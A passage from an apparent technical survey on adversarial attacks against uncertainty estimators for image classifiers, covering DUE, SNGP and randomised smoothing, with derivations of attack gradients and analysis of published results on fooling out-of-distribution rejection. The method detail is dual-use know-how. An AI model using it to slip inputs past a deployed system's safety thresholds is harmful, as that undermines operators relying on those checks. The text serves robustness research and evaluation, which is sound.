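$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower limit keeps different images apart. For this they use residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. The upper limit stops small changes from moving the features too far, and spectral normalisation enforces it by capping how much each layer can stretch distances.

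The upper limit sounds like a defence against small perturbations, but on CIFAR-10 it is far too loose for that. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the cap at about 3 per layer because lower values hurt accuracy, and over 28 layers such caps multiply to more than a trillion. The lower limit isn't certain either. A residual block $x+g(x)$ is sure to keep points apart only if $g$ stretches distances by a factor below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the network's downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that nothing guarantees correct uncertainty. (Jimenez and Katzfuss, in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, propose a method for regression that tolerates feature collapse and leaves the network's training alone.)

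DUE compares each image with a few inducing points $z_1,\dots,z_M$, which are learned points that represent the training data. It places them in feature space, where each class already forms a cluster, and ten are enough for CIFAR-10. Earlier versions of deep kernel learning placed them in image space and needed thousands. With ten points, training takes about 4% longer than for an ordinary network.

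Let $h=f_\theta(x)$ be the features of an image, $\mathbf k(h)$ its kernel values with the inducing points, and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between those points. For each class $c$, training learns a normal distribution with mean $m_c$ and covariance $S_c$ over the scores at the inducing points. The score at a new image is then normal with

$$\mu_c(h)=b_c+\mathbf k(h)^\top a_c,\qquad v_c(h)=k(h,h)-\mathbf k(h)^\top K^{-1}(K-S_c)K^{-1}\mathbf k(h),$$

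where $b_c$ is a learned constant and $a_c=K^{-1}(m_c-b_c\mathbf 1)$. Far from every inducing point, the kernel values vanish and the score returns to its prior, with mean $b_c$ and variance $k(h,h)$. If all classes have the same prior, the model then gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1.

To get probabilities, DUE draws 32 sets of scores, applies the softmax to each and averages:

$$\bar p_c=\frac1{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{softmax}\big(F^{(s)}\big)_c,\qquad F^{(s)}_c\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_c(h),v_c(h)\big).$$

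DUE uses the entropy of $\bar p$ as its uncertainty estimate. This estimate separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks.

### Is the sampling really an obstacle?

Zeng and colleagues say that they made DUE differentiable with the reparametrisation trick and implemented it as in the DUE paper. That paper mentions Monte Carlo sampling but not the trick, although its training procedure already depends on a gradient through the samples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues train the feature extractor and the Gaussian process together by gradient descent. For classification, they estimate the training objective from sampled scores, and the features affect that objective only through those scores. An attacker needs the same gradient, extended back from the features to the pixels.

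The software supports this reading. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built DUE on GPyTorch, an open-source library for Gaussian processes, and kept its default settings unless they stated otherwise. GPyTorch has two functions for drawing from a multivariate normal distribution. `rsample` returns the mean plus a root of the covariance times standard normal noise, while `sample` returns plain numbers that, according to the documentation, "cannot be backpropagated through".

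GPyTorch uses a single routine to draw the scores for both the training objective and prediction. The routine calls `rsample`, and the same line appears in a later version. If the Pyro library is installed, a separate branch of the code does the sampling, so an attacker should check the gradient there too. The official implementation, *DUE and SNGP* by y0ast, includes a trained CIFAR-10 model that anyone can use for this check.

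The exact average of the softmax is a smooth function of the ten means and ten variances, so it can be differentiated. It has no closed form, so GPyTorch estimates it by sampling. For two classes with the cumulative normal function, the library uses a formula instead. Gradients can pass through the samples, but prediction code that doesn't record the operations can still stop the attacker from computing them.

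If someone did use `sample` in DUE, the mistake would be easy to spot. The image affects the probabilities only through the sampled scores, so there would be no gradient with respect to the image. The same mistake is harder to spot in DeepAR, the forecaster from the previous section, because part of the gradient still passes through the hidden state.

For a softmax model, GPyTorch returns one set of probabilities per draw and leaves the averaging to the user. DUE averages the probabilities before taking the entropy. An attacker could mistakenly take the entropy of each set and then average, which gives only the expected data uncertainty.

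GPyTorch draws the scores of different images independently in training but jointly in prediction, so at prediction time one image's sampled scores can be correlated with those of others in the batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ignore these correlations at test time, which they consider especially important for detecting unfamiliar images. If an attacker altered a hundred letters at once and kept the correlations, each letter's gradient would pick up noise from the losses of the others. This noise averages to zero because the distribution of one letter's scores does not depend on the rest of the batch, and attacking one letter at a time avoids it.

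### One step from the loss to the pixels

Suppose the attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, $L=-\log\bar p_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the class that the model already ranks first. With $p^{(s)}$ for the probabilities from draw $s$, the derivative with respect to each sampled score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial F^{(s)}_c}=\frac{p^{(s)}_{\hat y}}{S\,\bar p_{\hat y}}\Big(p^{(s)}_c-\mathbf 1[c=\hat y]\Big).$$

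The symbol $\mathbf 1[c=\hat y]$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Each score equals $\mu_c+\sigma_c\eta^{(s)}_c$, where $\sigma_c=\sqrt{v_c}$ and the noise $\eta$ stays fixed, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu_c}=\sum_s\frac{\partial L}{\partial F^{(s)}_c},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_c}=\sum_s\eta^{(s)}_c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial F^{(s)}_c}.$$

The mean and standard deviation depend on the features through the kernel values. The gradient of each kernel value points towards its inducing point, as it pointed towards a training input in the earlier formulas. Ordinary backpropagation through the feature extractor then turns the gradient at $h$ into one number per pixel.

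In a small example with two classes and two draws, the target class's score has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the other class's score is fixed at 0, and the noise values are $+1$ and $-1$.

| Quantity | First draw | Second draw | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score | 3 | −1 | |
| Target's probability | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 |
| Derivative with respect to the score | −0.037 | −0.161 | |
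| Derivative with respect to the mean | | | −0.198 |
| Derivative with respect to the standard deviation | | | 0.124 |

The loss falls if the mean rises or the standard deviation shrinks. Suppose that moving the only feature away from the target's inducing point lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, each at a rate of 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the feature is then $0.198+0.124=0.322$, so the attacker can lower the loss by moving the feature back towards the inducing point. If the feature changes at a rate of 0.5 with one pixel and $-0.2$ with another, the pixel derivatives are 0.161 and $-0.064$. A signed step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount.

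The gradient can shrink toward zero far from the inducing points, as it did for the Gaussian processes on raw pixels. The Matérn kernel that van Amersfoort and colleagues used in one of their regression experiments decays more slowly, like $e^{-r/\ell}$ with the distance $r$. At 14 lengthscales it is still about $10^{-6}$, which is enough for a signed step, while the squared-exponential kernel rounds to zero.

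Averaging out sampling noise takes much less computation in DUE than in a dropout network. A thousand dropout samples take a thousand passes through the network, whereas a thousand DUE samples for ten classes take 10,000 random numbers and only one forward and one backward pass through the computationally intensive feature extractor. If the target's probability has a standard deviation of 0.15 across draws, the standard error of its average is 0.027 with 32 draws and 0.0015 with 10,000.

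Because the defender's average is still noisy, a letter whose exact average is 0.92 would fall below the 0.9 threshold in roughly one in five of the defender's sets of 32 draws. The attacker should therefore aim well above 0.9.

### The variational bound as a surrogate loss

Besides cross-entropy, Zeng and colleagues name the variational bound as a possible surrogate loss. It is the objective that DUE maximises in training,

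$$\sum_i\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid F_i)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(U)\,\Vert\,p(U)\big),$$

where $F_i$ are the scores of training image $i$, $U$ are the scores at the inducing points, and $q$ and $p$ are their learned and prior distributions. To use it in an attack, one puts the altered image and the label $\hat y$ in place of the training data. The following argument comes from the definitions alone, and Zeng and colleagues don't test it.

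The divergence term compares two distributions over the scores at the inducing points. Neither depends on the test image, so the term's gradient with respect to the image is zero. This leaves the attacker with the expected log-likelihood, $\mathbb E_q[\log p_{\hat y}]$, where $p_{\hat y}$ is the target's probability in a single draw.

Whether the model accepts the image depends instead on $\log\mathbb E_q[p_{\hat y}]$. With the signs reversed, these are the average of the losses and the loss of the average again, and GPyTorch provides separate functions for them, `expected_log_prob` and `log_marginal`. As with Bayesian neural networks,

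$$\mathbb E_q[\log p_{\hat y}]\le\log\mathbb E_q[p_{\hat y}] .$$

In an overconfidence attack, this inequality guarantees that an attacker who raises the left side to $\log 0.9=-0.105$ gets an averaged probability of at least 0.9. The guarantee holds for the exact average and for any set of draws on which the attacker computes both sides, but the defender's new draws can still give a slightly lower average.

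In an underconfidence attack, lowering the left side does not guarantee that the right side falls. Suppose two draws give the class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000001. The reported probability is their average, 0.45, but the bound, which averages their logarithms, corresponds to a probability of only 0.00095. The one very small value sharply lowers the bound but only halves the reported probability.

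With more draws the model may not even reject the image. If 31 of 32 draws give 0.99 and the last gives $10^{-30}$, the bound gives a probability of 0.11, but the averaged probability is 0.96 and the model accepts the image. The bound can also mislead an attacker who wants high confidence, because it can look poor after the attack has succeeded. In both cases, the averaged probability shows whether the attack worked.

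The bound also makes the standard deviation matter more relative to the mean. In the two-draw example above, the derivatives of the negative bound are $-0.389$ for the mean and $0.342$ for the standard deviation, so the standard deviation matters almost as much as the mean. Under the cross-entropy of the average, it mattered about 60% as much. The bound puts more emphasis on the draws where the target does badly, and reducing the spread of the scores helps those draws.

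An attacker can still use the bound to lower confidence by raising it for other classes. If the bounds for two classes both exceed $\log 0.1=-2.30$, both have averaged probabilities above 0.1, so no class can reach 0.9. The attacker can also lower confidence by raising the bound averaged over all ten classes. This average reaches its maximum only when every draw gives every class a probability of 0.1, and raising it forces down the cross-entropy between the averaged prediction and the uniform distribution.

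### Letters got through, but most house numbers did not

Zeng and colleagues ran the same two experiments on DUE as on DUQ, again with ten steps and a threshold of 0.9. The feature extractor was LeNet-5 for the letters and ResNet-18 for the house numbers.

| Unfamiliar images | Radius | Mean entropy, before and after | Rejected before | Rejected after | Net share let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
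| NotMNIST | 0.1 | 0.83, 0.09 | 69% | 1% | 99% |
| SVHN | 0.016 | 1.26, 1.05 | 95% | 81% | 15% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that DUE is much more robust on SVHN, but they don't explain why. The two experiments differ in so many ways that several explanations are possible.

The larger radius let the attacker change the letters more. If every pixel moves by the full radius, a letter moves a Euclidean distance of 2.8 and a house number only 0.89. But with the same two radii, the attack on DUQ was more successful on the house numbers, getting 28% of the rejected ones accepted, compared with 20% of the rejected letters. SNGP, which also has a Gaussian process output layer, failed almost completely on SVHN at a radius of 0.016. That radius is therefore large enough to defeat some estimators on these images, though it may be too small for DUE.

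The feature extractors also differ. DUE relies on residual connections to keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, and LeNet-5 has none. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that deep kernel learning with an ordinary fully connected extractor produced high-certainty predictions far from the training data. If letters already have nearly the same features as digits, an attacker needs to change those features only slightly. DUQ may have kept rejecting most letters because its gradient penalty doesn't require residual connections. However, SNGP's failure on SVHN shows that a constrained ResNet is not enough to protect every Gaussian process layer.

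The attack may also have failed on SVHN because the gradient was zero. If an image's features lie so far from the inducing points that the kernel values round to zero, the attack can't start. The scores then return to their priors, so the entropy should be close to its maximum of 2.30 if the classes have similar priors. Any image that the model rejects at 0.9 has an entropy of at least 0.33, so with 95% rejected and a mean entropy of 1.26, at most about 48% of the SVHN images could have been at the maximum. Since 81% stayed rejected, a gradient of exactly zero cannot explain every failure. A weak gradient that sampling noise overwhelms could affect more of the images.

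The attack's settings could also matter. Zeng and colleagues don't report the step size for DUE, the number of draws per step, or whether the loss was the bound or the cross-entropy of the average. If each of the ten steps was smaller than 0.0016, the attack could not have used the full radius on SVHN. The attack also targeted only the top class, which may not be the easiest one to push past 0.9.

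The CIFAR-10 model may simply have been underconfident. As with DUQ, this is hard to rule out without rejection rates for familiar images. Attacking both feature extractors on the same pair of datasets would at least separate the effect of the network from that of the images.

### Raising DUE's uncertainty

*On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (Manunza, 2021), a master's thesis from Turin, attacks DUE in the other direction by directly maximising the entropy of the averaged prediction, which avoids the difficulty with the bound.

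On a toy dataset with two features, Manunza compared the entropy attack with PGD on the label. The label attack moved points across the decision boundary, while the entropy attack moved most of them towards the boundary without crossing it. The entropy attack also pushed some points into regions without training data, where DUE's entropy is also high.

An attacker can also move the features into the empty regions, away from the inducing points. In DUE, this lowers the leading class's mean score and widens the spread, and both changes raise the entropy. The same approach often fails on an ordinary softmax network, which tends to stay confident far from its data. To lower DUE's entropy, the attacker has to bring the features close to inducing points that favour one class. This suggests that DUE should be easier to make underconfident than overconfident, but Zeng and colleagues and Manunza used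 different images and goals, so their results can't confirm it.

A defender can tell the two routes apart by looking at the draws. If two classes have equal scores on average, the total entropy is 0.69 on either route. Near the boundary, the difference between the scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.2. Nearly every draw then gives each class a probability of about one half, and the mutual information is 0.005. Far from the data, with a standard deviation of 5, most draws are confident but favor different classes, and the mutual information is about 0.45. A system that thresholds mutual information would therefore catch only the image far from the data.

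On CIFAR-10, Manunza trained DUE models on the entropy attack and then measured how often they kept the right label under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Models trained on ordinary PGD images were slightly more robust. Accuracy also dropped suddenly and briefly during training on the entropy attack, and Manunza suspects that spectral normalisation was the cause. With spectral normalisation turned off, that training became steadier and the models more robust. The models trained on PGD images also reached a higher accuracy under attack at first, but lost some of it as training went on. If spectral normalisation does interfere with adversarial training, a defender may have to choose between adversarial training and the constraint that keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones.

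## SNGP: attacking through the training computation

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) puts a Gaussian process on the features of a deep network, as DUE does. DUE's training objective depends on the variance of each class score, so its training gradient includes the effect of the variance. SNGP uses its variance only at prediction time. Zeng and colleagues attacked SNGP through its training computation, which is differentiable but omits the variance. They report that the attack still got nearly every house number past the 0.9 rule.

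*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP, which is designed to make a single network less certain as an image moves away from the training data. An ordinary network's confidence depends instead on the image's distance from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, SNGP was about as accurate as an ordinary network and took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

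The argument for this design uses a game between the model and nature, in which nature picks the worst possible labels for images outside the training domain. The model's best strategy there is to give every class the same probability. But nature doesn't alter the images in this game, so the argument doesn't cover an attacker who moves an unfamiliar image towards the training data.

Spectral normalisation serves the same purpose as in DUE. If the part that each residual block adds to its input stretches distances by a factor of at most $\alpha<1$, then $n$ blocks keep the distance between two images' features between $(1-\alpha)^n$ and $(1+\alpha)^n$ times the original distance. The upper limit is again too loose to stop small perturbations. For their image classifier, Liu and colleagues had to set the cap on each layer to 6 to preserve accuracy, which is too high for the guarantee to apply.

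### Cosines in place of a kernel

An exact Gaussian process compares a new image with every training image, which takes too long on large datasets. DUE gets around this with inducing points, and SNGP with random features. From the network's features $h$, the output layer computes $D$ numbers (1,024 for images),

$$r_j(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\big(\omega_j^\top h+b_j\big).$$

Before training, the program draws the entries of $\omega_j$ from a standard normal distribution and $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, then keeps them fixed.

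The dot product of two such vectors approximates the squared-exponential kernel. Since $2\cos A\cos B=\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B)$, and the second term averages to zero over the random $b_j$,

$$\mathbb E\big[r(h)^\top r(h')\big]=\mathbb E\big[\cos\big(\omega^\top(h-h')\big)\big]=e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}.$$

With 1,024 features, the approximation is typically off by about 0.03 for two images that have nothing in common.

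The mean score of class $c$ is now $\mu_c=\beta_c^\top r(h)$, where $\beta_c$ is a list of trained weights. The Gaussian process has become a linear classifier with 1,024 inputs, so uncertainty about the function has become uncertainty about the weights. The Laplace approximation describes this with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance $\Sigma_c$ gives the variance of the score:

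$$\Sigma_c^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_{ic}(1-p_{ic})\,r_i r_i^\top,\qquad v_c=r^\top\Sigma_c\,r .$$

The sum runs over the training images, and $p_{ic}$ is the probability the trained model assigns to class $c$ for image $i$. Each training image lowers the variance for images with similar features. Suppose 5,000 training images have nearly the same $r$, of length about 1, and each gets a probability of 0.99. A new image with a similar $r$ then has a variance of about 0.02, while one whose $r$ is at right angles to that of every training image has a variance of about 1.

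### The variance comes after training

At each training step, the program adjusts the network and the weights $\beta_c$ to lower the cross-entropy of the mean scores, a loss that does not include the variance, and then applies spectral normalisation. It adds up the terms of $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ only in the last epoch and inverts the matrix after the final step.

At prediction time, the program computes the mean scores as before and also computes their variance. The two papers combine the mean and variance differently. In the 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of scores from the normal distributions, applied the softmax to each set and averaged the results, which takes only one pass through the network. They left a formula without sampling to future work.

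The longer journal version, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, uses such a formula, the mean-field approximation:

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,v(x)}}\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\pi}{8}.$$

Liu and colleagues found that it performed about as well as sampling and used it for the results they report.

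For tasks with many classes, the journal version also uses one covariance shared by all classes instead of a separate one for each. All of an image's class scores are then divided by the same number, so the variance changes the model's confidence but never its label. An attacker who only wants to change the label can ignore the variance, as with two-class Gaussian processes, but one who wants to get past a threshold may have to account for it.

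How much the variance matters depends on its scale, which varies with the settings. In the formula above, the variance cannot exceed about 1. But in the 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues started the matrix $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ at 0.001 times the identity instead of the identity, which corresponds to a variance of about 1,000 for an image unlike any in the training data. In the journal version, they scale the variance by an amplitude that they fit on held-out data after training, so an attacker cannot learn it from the training computation.

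### What the training gradient leaves out

Zeng and colleagues say that they followed SNGP's training implementation to make sure the model was differentiable. If they computed the gradient from the mean scores alone, as the training algorithm does, then the attack was not optimized to reduce the variance.

For example, take two classes and let $m$ be the top class's lead in mean score. With a lead of 4 and a variance of 10, the training computation gives the top class a probability of

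$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}=0.982 .$$

At prediction, the mean-field formula divides the lead by $\sqrt{1+10\pi/8}=2.22$, which leaves 1.80 and gives a probability of 0.858. The model rejects the image even though the attacker's cross-entropy is 0.018, far below the 0.105 that corresponds to a probability of 0.9. An attacker who stopped once the loss fell below 0.105 would stop too early.

Sampling gives nearly the same value on average, 0.865, but the average of ten draws varies so much that the 2020 version would accept this image about one time in three.

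Larger variances widen the gap between the two computations:

| Variance | Lead needed to reach 0.9 at prediction | Training computation's probability at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 0.999999 |

Neither way of making predictions blocks the gradient. An attacker can reparametrise the sampled scores as in DUE, and the mean-field formula is a smooth function of the mean and the variance. With $z=m/\sqrt{1+\lambda v}$ for the rescaled lead,

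$$\nabla z=\frac{\nabla m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda v}}-\frac{\lambda\,m\,\nabla v}{2(1+\lambda v)^{3/2}} .$$

The training computation gives only $\nabla m$. In the example, raising the lead by 1 raises $z$ by 0.45, and lowering the variance by 1 raises $z$ by 0.072, so lowering the variance by about 6 has the same effect as raising the lead by 1.

Because of the missing term, a signed step can move a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the lead at a rate of 0.1 and the variance at a rate of 1. An attacker who follows the training gradient will brighten the pixel, but $z$ then changes at a rate of $0.045-0.072=-0.027$, and the reported confidence falls.

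### Both sets of images got through

Zeng and colleagues used the same settings as for DUE, with ten steps and a threshold of 0.9.

| Unfamiliar images | Radius | Mean entropy, before and after | Rejected before | Rejected after | Net share let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST | 0.1 | 1.22, 0.23 | 80% | 17% | 79% |
| SVHN | 0.016 | 1.04, 0.04 | 90% | 2% | 98% |

On SVHN, the attack was more successful against SNGP than against any other estimator, while DUE accepted only 15% of the images it had rejected before the attack. On the letters, however, the attack was more successful against DUE than against SNGP.

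Spectral normalisation doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since SNGP lost more of its rejections with the residual network than with LeNet-5. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues also found that removing spectral normalisation made little difference on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.964 without it and 0.960 with it.

Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether the rejection rates include the variance. If they also used the training computation to measure the results, the table reports rejection rates for a softmax over the mean scores, and a complete SNGP model might have rejected more of the attacked images. The high rejection rate before the attack doesn't show which computation they used, because the mean scores also shrink towards zero far from the training data, which lowers the confidence even without the variance.

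The entropy after the attack averaged 0.04, which means that a typical house number had a top probability above 0.99. With a variance of 10, this would take a lead of more than 10 in the two-class formula. So either the attack produced very large leads, the variance was small at the attacked images, or the entropy was measured without the variance.

### Why an incomplete gradient can be enough

If the results do include the variance, the attacker didn't need its gradient because the mean and the variance both depend on how similar an image is to the training data. Suppose a class has one training image, and its kernel value with the attacked image is $k$. In an exact Gaussian process, the mean is $a\,k$ and the variance is $1-c\,k^2$, for positive constants $a$ and $c$. Any step that raises the mean also lowers the variance, even though the attacker never computes the variance.

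With many training images, raising the mean and lowering the variance can conflict. In the earlier example with training points at $-1$ and $+1$, an attacker who starts at 3 and moves towards the data does both. But at 1.15, just past the training point at $+1$, moving further away raises both the mean and the variance. Unfamiliar images usually start far from the data, where the two goals tend to be compatible.

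A small variance could also have made the missing term unimportant. The table of leads shows that if the variance never exceeds 1, an image needs to reach only 0.93 on the training computation to pass at 0.9. PGD can also push the lead well past that point, because its signed steps keep their full size as the cross-entropy flattens. The lead can therefore keep growing until it outweighs a moderate variance.

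The random features may also have helped the attack. An exact Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel becomes flat far from its data, but a sum of 1,024 cosines keeps varying, so PGD nearly always has a nonzero gradient. In a one-dimensional regression test, Liu and colleagues saw the predictions fluctuate periodically where an exact Gaussian process would have settled at zero. The mean scores also contain no sampling noise. Both differences from DUE could explain part of the contrast on SVHN, though nobody has tested this.

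The same cosines could make the training gradient fail. An attacker who uses it to raise the mean score might reach a point far from any training image where the cosines still add up to a high score. If the trained weights are large, even a slight alignment between $r$ and $\beta_c$ gives class $c$ a large lead, and most of $r$ can still point in directions that the training data never covered. The variance would then stay high, so the complete model might reject the image even though the training computation gives a confident prediction.

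### What the full gradient would add

The full gradient takes little extra computation. The derivative of the variance with respect to the random features is $2\Sigma_c r$, and the program has already computed $\Sigma_c r$ to get the variance. Backpropagation then carries this derivative to the pixels together with the gradient of the mean.

An evaluator could run Zeng and colleagues' attack first and then continue from its final images with the gradient of the predicted probability. Recording the lead and the variance of each image would show why the remaining 17% of letters stayed rejected. If their leads were large, the variance was keeping them rejected, and the second attack would show whether the full gradient can overcome it. Small leads would mean that the first attack had failed at its own objective, so the missing term was probably not the main problem. On SVHN, the full gradient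 could add at most 2 percentage points, unless the published rate was calculated without the variance.

The missing term matters more when the attacker wants to raise the uncertainty. With a lead of 4 and a variance near zero, the model's confidence is 0.982. An attacker who uses only the mean scores has to cut the lead to 2.2 to get the image rejected. One who also uses the variance could leave the lead at 4 and raise the variance to 6, or change both by smaller amounts.

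It also matters when a system uses the variance itself as its uncertainty. In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues plot the variance for two toy datasets and suggest that it may detect unfamiliar inputs better than the probabilities do. The training gradient contains no information about the variance, so an attack could lower the variance only as a side effect of raising the mean.

For their main image experiments, they detected unfamiliar images with yet another measure, the Dempster–Shafer score,

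$$u=\frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $s_k$ the score of class $k$. This measure depends on how large the scores are, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them. With ten classes, a top score of 4 and nine scores of 0 give a top probability of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. Subtracting 4 from every score leaves the probability at 0.86 but raises the uncertainty to 0.90.

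In the journal version, this measure separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.960 for the top probability. Zeng and colleagues attacked the top probability, so their results don't show how many SVHN images would pass a threshold on this measure. To attack this measure, an attacker could maximise $\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$, which is smooth. Its gradient is the average of the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident in one class.

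## Votes and prediction sets: smoothing a hard count

The 0.9 rule that Zeng and colleagues attacked compares a smooth probability with a threshold, so an attacker can drop the comparison and raise the probability. This doesn't work on a randomly smoothed classifier or a conformal predictor, because each reports a count. The classifier counts votes, and the predictor counts the labels it can't rule out. Attackers have dealt with both by replacing each jump in the count with a smooth curve.

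### Votes under random noise

Randomised smoothing is a defence for labels that also produces an uncertainty estimate. The program adds random noise to the image many times, has an ordinary classifier $f$ label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

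They turn the vote shares into a radius, in Euclidean distance, within which no change to the image can alter the label:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the exact vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With two classes and $\sigma=0.25$, a winning share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a winning share of 0.99 gives 0.58.

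Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote shares, so the program estimates them. To certify a radius, it uses 100 votes to pick a class, then 100,000 more to find a value that the class's share almost certainly exceeds. It abstains if that value is one half or less. To predict a label without a radius, it can use far fewer votes, and it abstains unless the winner's lead is statistically significant. At Cohen and colleagues' significance level of 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 of 100 votes when only one other class receives any. On ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.25$, their classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

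Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstentions even inside the radius by bringing the shares of the top two classes close to one half each. For example, if the top class's exact share falls to 0.6, a classifier with 100 votes abstains about 90% of the time, while one with 10,000 votes almost never does.

The size of an attacker's change to the image limits how far the vote share can move. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that a change $\delta$ can shift $\Phi^{-1}$ of any class's share by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$, a change of length 0.25 can raise a share of 0.6 to at most 0.895, so no attack of that size can get the image past a rule that requires an exact share of at least 0.9. But spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length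 is only about 1/255 per value, and at 8/255 per value the limit is too loose to rule anything out.

### Attacking the averaged softmax

Each vote is an argmax, so its gradient is zero, and averaging those zeros over many votes doesn't recover the slope of the exact vote share.

Salman and colleagues replace each vote with the softmax probabilities $F$ that the network computes just before its argmax. To make the smoothed classifier lose the correct label $y$, they solve

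$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big].$$

This is the loss of the average. Cohen and colleagues had attacked their own classifier using the average of the losses instead, and Salman and colleagues attribute the attack's poor results to that objective.

Salman and colleagues estimate the average from noise samples and note that the logarithm makes the resulting gradient biased. The bias should do little harm here, because the logarithm only divides the gradient of the averaged probability by a positive number, which doesn't affect an attack whose steps all have the same length.

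The attack was tested on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, with 20 steps and up to 128 noise samples per step. With one sample, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the network without noise. The attack reuses the same noise at every step, so with one sample it probably fooled the network only under that particular noise. It grew stronger with more samples and stopped improving noticeably at 128, where it takes 2,560 forward and backward passes per image.

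The score-function estimator can work with the hard votes directly, but Salman and colleagues found it quite weak and suspect that its high variance is the cause. A rough calculation supports this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 image with 128 votes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.13 at best.

Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the attack's altered images. With this training, the share of CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifier provably got right within a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and the share of ImageNet images rose from 49% to 56%. The best CIFAR-10 models at that radius abstained from certifying 3.3% of images, compared with 15.2% for Cohen and colleagues' models. These figures are stronger evidence than accuracy under attack because they don't depend on finding the best attack.

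Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error, so the experiment's accuracy under attack doesn't show whether the classifier abstained or confidently chose the wrong label. The difference matters for uncertainty because a user would much prefer an abstention to a confident mistake.

### When probabilities and votes name different winners

The class with the highest average probability can differ from the class with the most votes. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns class A a probability of 0.55 on six noisy copies of an input and 0.10 on four others. A wins the vote by six to four, but its average probability is only 0.37, so B wins the average. If A is the correct label, an attacker who watches the average will think the attack has succeeded, but a smoothed classifier with these vote shares and 10,000 votes would still return A.

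Salman and colleagues describe a family of surrogates between the two. They multiply the network's scores $z$ by a constant $\beta$ before the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{\beta z_y}}{\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a vote. $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature, the more common name for this setting. The table shows the example at three values of $\beta$. Each slope is the derivative of a copy's probability with respect to its original log-odds for A.

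| $\beta$ | Averaged probability of A | Slope for a copy at 0.55 | Slope for a copy at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.04 | $3\times10^{-9}$ |
| 100 | 0.60 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-93}$ |

At $\beta=10$ the average gives the right winner, and nearly all of the gradient comes from the six copies that still vote for A. At $\beta=100$ the average matches the vote share, but the gradient almost vanishes. Salman and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and left open whether a larger value would strengthen the attack. In their experiments, images that fooled the averaged softmax generally fooled the vote too, but an attacker should still count real votes, with fresh noise, before claiming success.

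Other voting systems need the same kind of replacement. *RS-Del* (2023) smooths a sequence classifier by randomly deleting elements instead of adding noise, and it attacks the smoothed classifier through averaged softmax scores, as Salman and colleagues did. For ensembles that take a majority vote, *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that earlier attackers summed the networks' scores. Summing can misrepresent the vote more than averaging probabilities does, because one network with very large scores can outweigh the rest. If A's score is 2 higher than B's in two networks and 5 lower in the third, A wins both the vote and the averaged softmax (with 0.59), but B wins the sum.

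### Prediction sets and their threshold

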